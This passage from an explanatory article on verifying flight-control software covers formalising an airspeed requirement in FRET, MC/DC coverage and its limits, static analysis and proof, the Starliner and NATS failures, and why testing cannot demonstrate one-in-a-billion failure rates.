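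The requirement's wording allows both readings. Under the lenient one, an aircraft could spend most of a flight below 100 m/s, as long as it briefly reached 101 m/s every few seconds. A safety engineer worried about stalls would presumably want the stricter one, but a tester could write eight passing tests based on the lenient one.

The limits in a requirement also need careful wording. *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou et al., 2022) uses a version of AP-031 that requires "at least 100 m/s within 10 seconds". An autopilot that reached exactly 100 m/s after exactly 10 seconds would meet that version but not AP-031 itself.

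### Writing the requirement in FRET

NASA developed the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) to deal with such ambiguity. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish, and the tool translates them into logic. In *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020) present FRETish as a compromise between ordinary language, which is too ambiguous for formal analysis, and mathematical notation, which is unintuitive. A FRETish requirement consists of the word "shall" and up to five other fields.

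| Field | What it specifies | Entry for the airspeed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | The period in which the requirement applies | in flight mode |
| Condition (optional) | What triggers it | if airspeed < 100 |
| Component | What has to comply | the aircraft |
| Timing (optional) | When the response must occur | within 10 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy (airspeed >= 100) |

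These entries, from Perez and colleagues' version, have definite meanings. The ten seconds start when the airspeed falls below 100 m/s, or at the first moment of flight if it is already below that speed. The response has to be true at least once in that time, so FRET produces the lenient reading. FRET also has a diagram of the time window and a simulator, where the engineer can notice that this isn't what they meant.

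The component has also changed from the autopilot to the aircraft. The formula refers only to flight mode and airspeed, so a recovery caused by the pilot or a gust of wind would also satisfy it.

### The requirement as a formula

FRET's output is in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logical words such as "and" and "if". For a statement *p* about the aircraft, the operators needed here are:

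- *G p*: *p* is true now and at every later moment;
- *F*<sub>[0,10)</sub> *p*: *p* is true at some moment from now until just before 10 seconds have passed;
- *Y p*: *p* was true at the previous sample;
- *H p*: *p* has been true at every moment so far;
- *O*<sub><10</sub> *p*: *p* has been true at least once in the last 10 seconds, not counting the moment exactly 10 seconds ago;
- *O*<sub>=10</sub> *p*: *p* was true exactly 10 seconds ago.

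Let *v* be the airspeed in metres per second. A drop is a moment when the airspeed is below 100 and was not below 100 at the previous sample:

$$\text{drop} = (v < 100) \land Y(v \geq 100).$$

The lenient reading of AP-031 is then

$$G\big((\text{flying} \land \text{drop}) \rightarrow F_{[0,10)}\,(v > 100)\big).$$

In words, whenever a drop occurs in flight, the airspeed exceeds 100 at some moment less than 10 seconds later. The stricter reading needs one more operator:

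$$G\big((\text{flying} \land \text{drop}) \rightarrow F_{[0,10)}\,G_{[0,5]}\,(v > 100)\big).$$

Here, the airspeed has to rise above 100 in time and stay there for the next five seconds. The number 5 doesn't appear in the English requirement. Before anyone can write the formula, somebody has to choose how long a recovery must last, and that discussion takes much less work before the code exists.

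FRET's response field can't contain operators such as *G*, so an engineer who wants the stricter reading could define a variable that becomes true once the airspeed has been above 100 m/s for five seconds. The requirement would then be that this variable becomes true within 15 seconds of the drop.

For use during flight, FRET writes formulas that refer only to the past, because a monitor can't wait for the future. Leaving out the parts that handle the start and end of flight mode, its formula for the airspeed requirement amounts to

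$$H\big(O_{=10}\,\text{drop} \rightarrow O_{<10}\,(v \geq 100)\big).$$

If a drop happened exactly 10 seconds ago, the airspeed must have been at least 100 m/s at some point since. The full formula takes up about eight lines of the paper, and Perez and colleagues consider it error-prone to write such formulas by hand. Other tools can turn the formula into monitor code.

### Checking requirements against each other

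Once requirements are written as formulas, software can check them for conflicts. A set of requirements is consistent if at least one possible course of events satisfies them all. For example, a requirement that the airspeed stay above 105 m/s throughout flight is inconsistent with one that it stay below 102 m/s, so no program can satisfy both.

Other conflicts are harder to see. Suppose a second requirement tells the autopilot to hold the new speed for 15 seconds after any drop, to prevent constant throttle changes. After a drop to 95 m/s, the autopilot can't hold 95 m/s for 15 seconds and also exceed 100 m/s in less than 10 seconds, as the first requires. The two requirements are still logically consistent, because a flight in which the airspeed never drops satisfies both.

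A stronger check, realisability, catches this conflict. It tests whether some controller could meet the requirements whatever its surroundings do. Let *x* stand for everything that happens to the controller, such as gusts and sensor readings, *y* for its outputs, and φ for the requirements. Then

$$\text{consistent: } \exists x\, \exists y\; \varphi(x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{realisable: } \exists f\, \forall x\; \varphi(x, f(x)),$$

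where *f* is the controller's rule for choosing outputs, and may use only the inputs received so far. A gust can cause a drop at any time, and no rule can then satisfy both requirements, so the pair is unrealisable.

Whether AP-031 is realisable also depends on the assumptions engineers supply. If they assume the autopilot sets airspeed directly, the requirement is trivially realisable, but if they let the wind change airspeed without limit, no autopilot can satisfy it. A useful check needs limits on the gusts, the available thrust and the height the aircraft can safely lose.

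Formal requirements can also reveal errors in a finished design. Lockheed Martin published ten challenge problems, each with written requirements and a working model of a control system. Perez and colleagues generated code from two of the models and fed it random inputs while monitors checked it against the FRETish requirements. In both problems, some inputs made the code violate requirements, which agreed with earlier results from model checkers, tools that search a model's possible behaviours for violations. Random testing sometimes produced a result within seconds where the model checkers had run out of time. The trial covered only two problems, and a violation shows only that the code and the requirement disagree, so an engineer still has to decide which is wrong.

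### The limits of formal checks

These methods compare one formal description with another, so they can't detect a need or a fact that nobody has written down. The basic MCAS rule, to move the nose down when the sensor reads a high angle, could be consistent, realisable and correctly coded. A proof that MCAS kept the aircraft safe would also have needed two assumptions, that the sensor was right and that pilots would react in about four seconds. Writing these assumptions down would have made them easier to challenge, but logic could not have shown that they were false. Dutle and colleagues similarly warn that properties proved of an inaccurate model may not hold for the real system.

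For Mars Polar Lander, engineers could have formally checked whether the software requirements and the assumptions about the hardware together guaranteed every system requirement. That check would have failed because the 40-metre sentence was missing from the software specification. But it would have predicted an engine shutdown only if somebody had also recorded that unfolding legs can produce false signals, which the people who ran the leg tests knew.

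AP-031 may have a similar gap. Airliners with their flaps extended can fly safely at well below 100 m/s, and they normally do so when landing. If the research aircraft is similar, every normal approach violates AP-031, because an aircraft on approach is still flying. Both formulas reproduce the mistake, and an autopilot could satisfy either one by not slowing down. A pilot who saw the simulator mark an ordinary landing as a violation would spot the problem immediately.

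## What testing, static analysis and proof can show

A formal version of the airspeed requirement states what the engineers think the autopilot has to do. They still need evidence that the code does it. Tests show what a program does with the inputs tried. Static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, and mathematical proof can cover every input. But both check only stated properties, and both depend on assumptions about everything outside the code.

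### One decision and four tests

Suppose the autopilot adds thrust whenever this expression is true:

$$(A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } C$$

*A* means that the airspeed is below 100 m/s, *B* that the aircraft is flying, and *C* that the pilot has pressed the go-around button, which commands thrust to abandon a landing. *A*, *B* and *C* are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision with eight possible input combinations.

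| Test | A | B | C | Add thrust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | yes |
| 6 | false | true | false | no |
| 7 | false | false | true | yes |
| 8 | false | false | false | no |

Testing all eight combinations is easy, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024. NASA advises engineers to rewrite requirements to avoid such decisions if they can, and to use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) when they can't run every combination. As NASA's *SWE-219* defines it, the tests must use every entry and exit point in the code, produce every outcome of each decision, make each condition both true and false, and show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome. In this example, tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 are enough.

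| Condition | Pair of tests | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 6 | With B true and C false, changing A changes the result |
| B | 2 and 4 | With A true and C false, changing B changes the result |
| C | 3 and 4 | With A true and B false, changing C changes the result |

In general, a decision with *N* separate conditions needs at least *N* + 1 tests instead of 2<sup>*N*</sup>, so ten conditions need 11.

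SWE-219 requires 100% MC/DC for every safety-critical component, and a technical authority must approve any shortfall. NASA expects projects to measure coverage by running tests, but accepts analysis or inspection for code that tests can't reach. NASA is more lenient with off-the-shelf operating systems such as VxWorks. Few of these systems can reach 100%, and projects often rely on the vendor's certification and testing instead.

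In civil aviation, modified condition/decision coverage is required only for Level A software, although NASA's page lists Levels A and B. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that regulators use coverage as one measure of how complete testing is because nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality and testing every possible input is rarely practical. Civil developers are supposed to write their tests from the requirements and then measure coverage to find what those tests missed.

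Tests that achieve full coverage can still miss a mistake in the decision. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "*A* and (*B* or *C*)", tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 would give the same results for both versions and would satisfy MC/DC for the wrong version too. The testers would report full coverage and no failures, but a pilot who pressed the go-around button at 120 m/s would get no extra thrust. Replacing test 3 with test 5 would also satisfy the criterion, and would expose the mistake.

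### The complexity limit

NASA also limits how complicated each piece of safety-critical code may be. SWE-220 sets a maximum of 15 for cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a routine. NASA's *SWE-220* gives the formula

$$\text{complexity} = E - N + 2,$$

where *N* is the number of nodes in a diagram of the routine's flow and *E* the number of connections between them. A single "if" with two branches has four nodes (the test, the two branches and the point where they rejoin) and four connections, so its complexity is 2. Each further "if" adds one.

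The limit is meant to reduce risk, make testing easier and increase reliability. NASA cites studies in which the most complex functions also tended to contain the most defects, though it acknowledges that results vary. Before NASA adopted the rule, its Chief Engineer commissioned a study of whether to require such a measure. A project manager can approve a component that exceeds 15, with a written rationale.

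The limit is stricter if a tool counts every condition instead of every decision. The thrust example has a complexity of 4 when conditions are counted and 2 when decisions are counted. NASA doesn't prescribe either method.

A routine within the complexity limit can still have far more paths than anyone will test. Fourteen separate "if" statements in a row have a complexity of 15 but 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, paths. If each has a single condition and the conditions are independent, two tests achieve full MC/DC, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. Neither test would reveal a fault that appears only when the third condition is true and the ninth is false. NASA's statement that MC/DC ensures "thorough testing of all execution paths" is therefore too strong.

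### What full coverage misses

Code coverage can't reveal missing code because it only measures how much of the existing code the tests run. Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, probably needed one more line to clear a false touchdown signal, and a coverage tool couldn't have reported that line as untested. NASA's SWE-220 page uses the lander as a lesson about complex logic, but limiting complexity wouldn't have added the missing line either.

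Coverage can also miss numerical errors. The counter that overflows after 248 days may sit in a single statement that adds one, and a test covers that statement by running it once, without reaching the overflow. Coverage doesn't record the relative timing of events, so it can't distinguish a routine that ran without interruption from one that the computer paused halfway. It also doesn't show whether the requirement was right. Boeing could have achieved full MC/DC on the MCAS software and still had a system that relied on one faulty sensor. Coverage means very little for neural networks, because their behaviour depends more on numerical weights than on branches.

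### Experiments on coverage

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, measured how many faults coverage-driven tests find in seven systems: four from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. The researchers made 250 versions of each system, each with one planted fault, and discarded those that behaved just like the original. They then used a tool to generate tests to satisfy MC/DC or one of three other criteria, and compared these with the same number of random tests.

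On the Rockwell Collins systems, tests built for MC/DC and two simpler criteria found significantly fewer faults than random tests, up to 40.6% fewer when the testers could see only the system's outputs. On the other three systems, tests built for these criteria matched or beat random tests but generally found fewer than half the faults.

One reason is that a test can change a condition without the change reaching an output. The fourth criterion, Observable MC/DC, requires the effect to be visible to the tester, and it generally did as well as random testing or better. Coverage also worked better as a check on tests generated by other means than as a target for generating them. When the team generated random tests and then kept a subset that achieved coverage, the subset sometimes found up to about 13% more faults than a random set of the same size.

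These results apply to tests that a tool generated only to reach a coverage target. Tests that engineers write from requirements, as the civil standard expects, may do much better. Gay and colleagues cite an evaluation by Dupuy and Leveson in which adding MC/DC to functional testing improved the tests. The experiments undermine the idea that a project can reach 100% coverage automatically and call its testing thorough, but they don't show that MC/DC is useless.

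How programmers arrange code also affects the result. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, found that developers have an economic incentive to "cheat" by measuring coverage on simply structured code. For instance, a programmer could split the thrust decision into two statements, *D* = *A* and *B*, followed by *D* or *C*, without changing what the program computes. Tests 2, 3 and 6 then satisfy MC/DC for each statement, one test fewer than before. But the evidence is weaker, because no pair of these tests shows that *B* alone affects the thrust.

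### Starliner and the test that stopped too early

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew on 20 December 2019, on a test flight to the International Space Station. Starliner's software was supposed to set the mission clock from the Atlas V rocket's computer, but it read the time too early, which left the clock about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule behaved as if it were in a different phase of the mission. It missed the burn that should have put it into orbit and wasted propellant on small thruster firings. Controllers got it into a stable orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to reach the station.

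While the capsule was in orbit, engineers reviewed other parts of the software and found an error in the thruster commands for disposing of the service module, the section that the capsule sheds before re-entry. Firing the wrong thrusters could have pushed the module back into the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction, and Starliner landed safely on 22 December.

Boeing had tested the mission in segments. John Mulholland, then the programme's manager, told reporters in February 2020 that the joint test with the rocket's software ended at separation. If that test had continued to the orbital burn, the engineers would have seen the capsule miss it. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. For the disposal sequence, Boeing had used an emulator instead of the actual thruster controller, and the emulator contained the wrong thruster layout. A longer run on the same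 emulator might have missed the layout error.

NASA and Boeing's joint review produced 80 recommendations, including one to run a full end-to-end test before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible. Such a test would have easily caught the clock error because it occurred on every run.

### The defect with a one-millisecond window

Other faults appear only when two events coincide, and a longer test may not help much. NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, had such a failure on 8 September 2026 in the ground system that stores and distributes flight data (NATS, 2026). The software was not flight-critical in the sense of flying an aircraft, and controllers could see aircraft on radar and speak to pilots throughout. But they had to hand over flights manually and restrict traffic, and more than 2,000 flights were delayed, cancelled or diverted.

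The sequence began at 10:00 with a valid manual request for a squawk, the code an aircraft transmits so that controllers can identify it. According to Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*, the system paused the request to deal with a higher-priority message, as it was designed to do. The message arrived during the one millisecond when the software was partway through updating a value. When the request resumed, it produced corrupted data, which spread to some later updates. Two minutes after the request, the link to the London control centre dropped for 45 seconds, and engineers found no hardware fault.

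Testers could miss this defect because triggering it requires a priority message to arrive in a particular millisecond. If these messages arrived at random about once a second, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000 per request, and a test campaign with 100 manual requests would have less than a 10% chance of triggering the defect. At one message a minute, the chance per request would fall to 1 in 60,000. The real rates may be quite different, but NATS describes the defect as old and previously unknown, so years of live operation evidently did not expose it.

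Xinhua's *Software defect blamed for major British air traffic disruption* (2026) reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority is investigating why nobody found the defect sooner. The regulator's first report is due by the end of January 2027, according to *Britische Luftfahrtbehörde untersucht Softwareausfall bei Flugsicherung Nats* on the German trade site airliners.de.

### Static analysis with intervals

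Static analysis can find some faults without running the program on an input that triggers them. In abstract interpretation, a tool replaces each variable's exact value with a description of all the values it might have. The simplest description is an interval, defined by a lowest and a highest value.

Suppose the autopilot calculates how far the airspeed is below 100 m/s and multiplies the shortfall by 400 to get a thrust command. It stores the command in a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. The airspeed sensor gives whole numbers from 0 to 300.

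| Program step | Interval after the step |
|---|---|
| Read the airspeed *v* | *v* from 0 to 300 |
| Continue only if *v* < 100 | *v* from 0 to 99 |
| Set the shortfall *s* = 100 − *v* | *s* from 1 to 100 |
| Set the command *c* = 400 × *s* | *c* from 400 to 40,000 |

The last interval exceeds 32,767, so the tool reports a possible overflow. Tests at 95 and 105 m/s would give full MC/DC for this code but miss the overflow, which occurs only at 18 m/s or below. A blocked airspeed probe could produce such a reading in flight. At a reading of zero, the command of 40,000 would typically wrap around to −25,536, and the autopilot would command less thrust instead of more.

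An analyser needs an extra step, called widening, to handle loops. If it followed the 248-day counter tick by tick, it would compute the intervals 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and so on, more than two billion times. With widening, it replaces an interval whose upper end keeps growing with one that has no upper limit, and can then warn of the overflow within seconds.

Static analysis that considers every possible value produces false alarms. Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 10 and *y* is a copy of *x*. Then *y* − *x* + 5 is always 5, but a tool that tracks only intervals does not record that *x* and *y* are equal. It calculates a range from −5 to 15, which includes zero, so it warns that dividing by this number could fail. An engineer has to examine each warning and can easily overlook a real error when there are thousands of them.

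Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris addressed this problem with Astrée, an analyser they designed for flight-control code. An early version gave about 1,200 false alarms on a large Airbus program. The team added more precise descriptions of the calculations such programs use, including digital filters. In November 2003, Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. It showed automatically that the program contained none of the run-time errors it checks for, such as overflows, division by zero and reading past the end of an array. Airbus then applied it to the A380's flight-control code.

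That result is much stronger than a clean test campaign because it covers every execution that the analyser's assumptions allow. But it depended on the program being unusually regular, essentially one large loop without dynamic memory allocation. An autopilot that reduced thrust at every low airspeed could also pass the analysis, because reducing thrust isn't a run-time error. Many other static analysis tools look only for suspicious patterns, so a report of no errors from them proves much less.

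### Model checking and deductive proof

Model checkers, which search a model's possible behaviours for violations, are well suited to faults that depend on the order of events. Suppose a routine assigning a code to an aircraft reads that 4271 is free, then marks it as taken in the next step. If an interruption between the two steps assigns the same code to another aircraft, both aircraft have 4271. The NATS defect may have worked differently, but it had a similarly narrow window in which the fault could occur. A test would expose the fault in this example only if the interruption happened to fall between the two steps. A model checker tries the interruption before, between and after them, and reports the sequence that gives two aircraft the same code.

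Model checking is difficult because there are so many possibilities to cover. If a routine has 20 steps and five different interruptions can each occur once at any point, there are 25!/20!, or about 6.4 million, possible orders. Including the values of the variables can make the number far too large to check one by one. Model checkers handle large sets of states together, but engineers often still have to simplify the model, and a simplification can remove the fault they are looking for.

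Rockwell Collins used model checking on the software that decides which information appears on which cockpit display. Its engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 design errors, which they could correct before testing the finished product. In a separate trial, one team used model checking and another used testing on the same component of an uncrewed aircraft's flight-control software. The model-checking team found 12 errors and the testing team found none, but one component is a small sample, and different tests might have found some errors.

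Deductive proof works directly from the program's text and doesn't need to explore states. The engineer states what is true before a piece of code runs and what must be true afterwards. For the thrust command, one way to prevent the overflow is to cap the shortfall *s* at 50:

$$\{1 \le s \le 100\}\quad \text{if } s > 50 \text{ then } s := 50;\;\; c := 400 \times s \quad \{400 \le c \le 20{,}000\}$$

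The statements in braces are the starting assumption and the promised result. If *s* was above 50, it is now 50, and otherwise it hasn't changed. Either way, *s* lies between 1 and 50, so 400 times *s* lies between 400 and 20,000. The proof covers all 100 starting values with two cases. For a loop, the engineer also has to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass. Finding good invariants takes much of the effort in a large proof.

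### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

Airbus began replacing some unit tests with deductive proofs in the early 2000s, including for parts of the A380's software. Engineers wrote each C function's low-level requirements as logical statements and used a tool called Caveat to prove that the function met them. RTCA gave the practice a standard framework in December 2011 with DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

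Under DO-333, a developer can use formal analysis in place of many reviews of requirements, design and source code. Formal analysis can also replace some tests of whether the code meets its low-level requirements, if the developer shows that properties proved for the source code also hold for the compiled program. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must justify every assumption.

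When proofs replace tests, there may be no test runs from which to measure coverage, so DO-333 substitutes other goals. The developer must show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that there are no unintended data flows between parts of the program, and that the program contains no superfluous code.

Under DO-333, developers still have to test the software on the target computer to show that the two work together.

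### What every proof assumes

A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. Some of the bugs made the compiler silently produce wrong code. The team also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved most of its translation steps correct. They found no errors in the proved part after about six years of processor time, but did find errors in parts that the proof didn't cover.

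A proof also assumes that the processor executes each instruction as its manual describes. A single event upset can change a stored value after the program has calculated it correctly, and an interruption that the proof does not model can change the value during the calculation. The proof of the cap on thrust also depends on an assumption about the input. If another part of the software passed a shortfall of −200, the code would compute −80,000 and overflow, but the proof would still be valid because it does not cover that input.

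In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, published such assumptions along with their proof that about 8,700 lines of C met a formal specification. They assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code were correct. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the assumption about the compiler. Boeing flew seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter in a US defence research programme.

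Engineers still have to test a proof's assumptions about gusts and sensors against real conditions, including when they prove a runtime monitor's code correct.

### AI-assisted proof and test generation

Most flight software doesn't have a proof like seL4's, mainly because such proofs take so much labour. Language models could greatly reduce that labour. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, a language with a highly automated prover, 44% in Verus, a proof tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to spell out more of the argument. On the easier task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

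Most of these programs are much smaller and simpler than an autopilot, so the percentages don't transfer directly to flight code. The models have also improved since then. The approach is promising for flight software because a proof checker verifies each step and rejects false arguments, so engineers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. They do still have to trust the specification. If it requires only that the thrust command not exceed 20,000, a routine that always returns zero satisfies it. An AI that writes both the specification and the code could make this mistake, and the checker would still accept the proof.

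No tool can check generated tests the way a proof checker checks generated proofs. A project can let a language model add tests until the coverage tool reports 100%, but this makes coverage the target, which Gay and colleagues found risky. Someone also has to work out the correct result for each test independently of the code, or the tests will miss mistakes like confusing knots with metres per second.

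AI isn't always necessary for this task. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (2025) gives fixed rules for producing the minimum *N* + 1 tests for any decision with *N* conditions, each appearing once. On decisions from the specification of TCAS II, the system that warns airliners of impending collisions, an independent coverage tool confirmed 100% MC/DC every time. The minimum for "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" is four tests, which would catch the misplaced brackets only if they include test 5.

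## Why testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability

Civil regulators want a catastrophic failure condition, such as the elevators swinging fully down without a command, to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. To show by testing that its flight-control software is this reliable, a manufacturer would have to run it for hundreds of thousands of years without a failure.

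### Where one in a billion comes from

The number dates from the certification of Concorde. As the FAA recounts in an appendix to its system safety guidance, the British authorities put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of such accidents. Analysing every hazard to check the combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

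$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the value because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the value as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours over 30 years, which gives about a 10% chance that one such failure occurs.

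The target applies to a failure condition of the aircraft's systems. The FAA uses the number only for causes that are "statistically controllable", such as parts wearing out, and leaves design mistakes to development assurance. But if a design fault in one program can swing the elevators down, the failure condition will occur at least as often as the fault causes it, whichever method the regulator uses to assess it.

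### How long a test would take

Suppose that the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. If testers see no failure, they can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. Setting the probability equal to a small number α gives an upper bound on the rate, with confidence 1 − α:

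$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{T}.$$

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln α is about 4.6, so lowering the bound to one in a billion per hour takes about 4.6 billion hours of testing.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
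| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to 6.6 billion hours. In practice, the developers would correct the fault, and the testers would have a new program to test.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume a constant failure rate and test inputs that match the inputs in flight. If 1,000 machines each ran for 100 days, they would accumulate 2.4 million hours, and the formula would give a bound of about two failures per million hours. But no machine would have run long enough to reveal the 248-day counter overflow.

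### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the possible shortcuts, including reliability growth models, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). These models use the failure rates measured as programmers remove successive bugs to predict the rate after further corrections. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend to a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

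Testing takes so long because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Faster computers weaken part of this argument. Butler and Finelli expected tests of flight software to run no faster than real time. If an emulator could run an autopilot 1,000 times faster, 10,000 such emulators would complete 4.6 billion simulated hours in 19 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a sequel to their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test oracle, the means of judging each output, is completely trustworthy. At ten outputs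 per simulated second, the oracle would have to judge about 170 trillion outputs over those 4.6 billion hours.

The simulator would also have to produce gusts, sensor faults and pilot actions as often as they occur in flight, including combinations so rare that nobody has records of them. If it never simulated two airspeed probes blocked at once, a billion hours of testing would not show how the autopilot handles that failure.

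### What a clean test entitles an engineer to believe

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a program is to keep working after a clean test. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. Suppose that an engineer knows nothing about the rate and gives every value equal weight. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability density for each rate λ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

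$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, the probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours support only a 50% chance of another thousand. The chance of getting through the next ten-hour flight is 99%, but it falls to one in 100,000 for a fleet's 100 million hours.

An engineer with good reasons to trust the software can start from a more favourable prior, but most of the confidence must then come from that prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours of testing without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the engineer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

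### Why separately written versions don't solve the problem

Since three computers with independent hardware faults are far more reliable than one, engineers have tried to get the same benefit for design faults. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that 1,000 machines could demonstrate in 19 days. If the failures were independent, two or more versions would fail in the same hour with a probability of about

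$$3 \times (10^{-5})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-10},$$

which would meet the civil target.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

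The programs were good. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. Given the measured failure rates of the individual programs, independent failures would have produced about 126 inputs on which at least two programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

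Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other, so habits learned by classmates couldn't be the whole explanation.

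Versions can also fail together when their mistakes differ, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they do so on one in 4,000.

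Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment, arguing that the students in it had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small. In their own study of six versions, identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults without testing whether the failures were independent. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ.

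The criticism about size was fair, since the programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that their result might not extend to other applications. But a later NASA-led experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supports them. It used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. By Knight and Leveson's account, the team, which included John Kelly, one of their critics, also found that failures were not independent.

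Extra versions still help. In the 1986 experiment, voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004 per input. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001.

A better experiment couldn't show that software versions fail independently enough for aircraft. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

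Cost used to limit N-version programming, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. Lower cost does not make the versions' failures independent, however. Versions from a single model might share even more mistakes than versions from 27 students, because the same training shaped all of the model's versions.

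### Certifying software without a failure rate

DO-178C attaches no failure rate to software, so even at Level A, nobody has to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the explanation that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected to the same position in earlier versions of the standard. They thought regulators required a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted evidence that fell short. In their 2011 article, they acknowledged that some people had called this a caricature. The regulators' position is consistent if the required probability covers only random faults. But that figure came from an estimate of all accidents caused by aircraft systems, and design faults can cause such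 accidents too.

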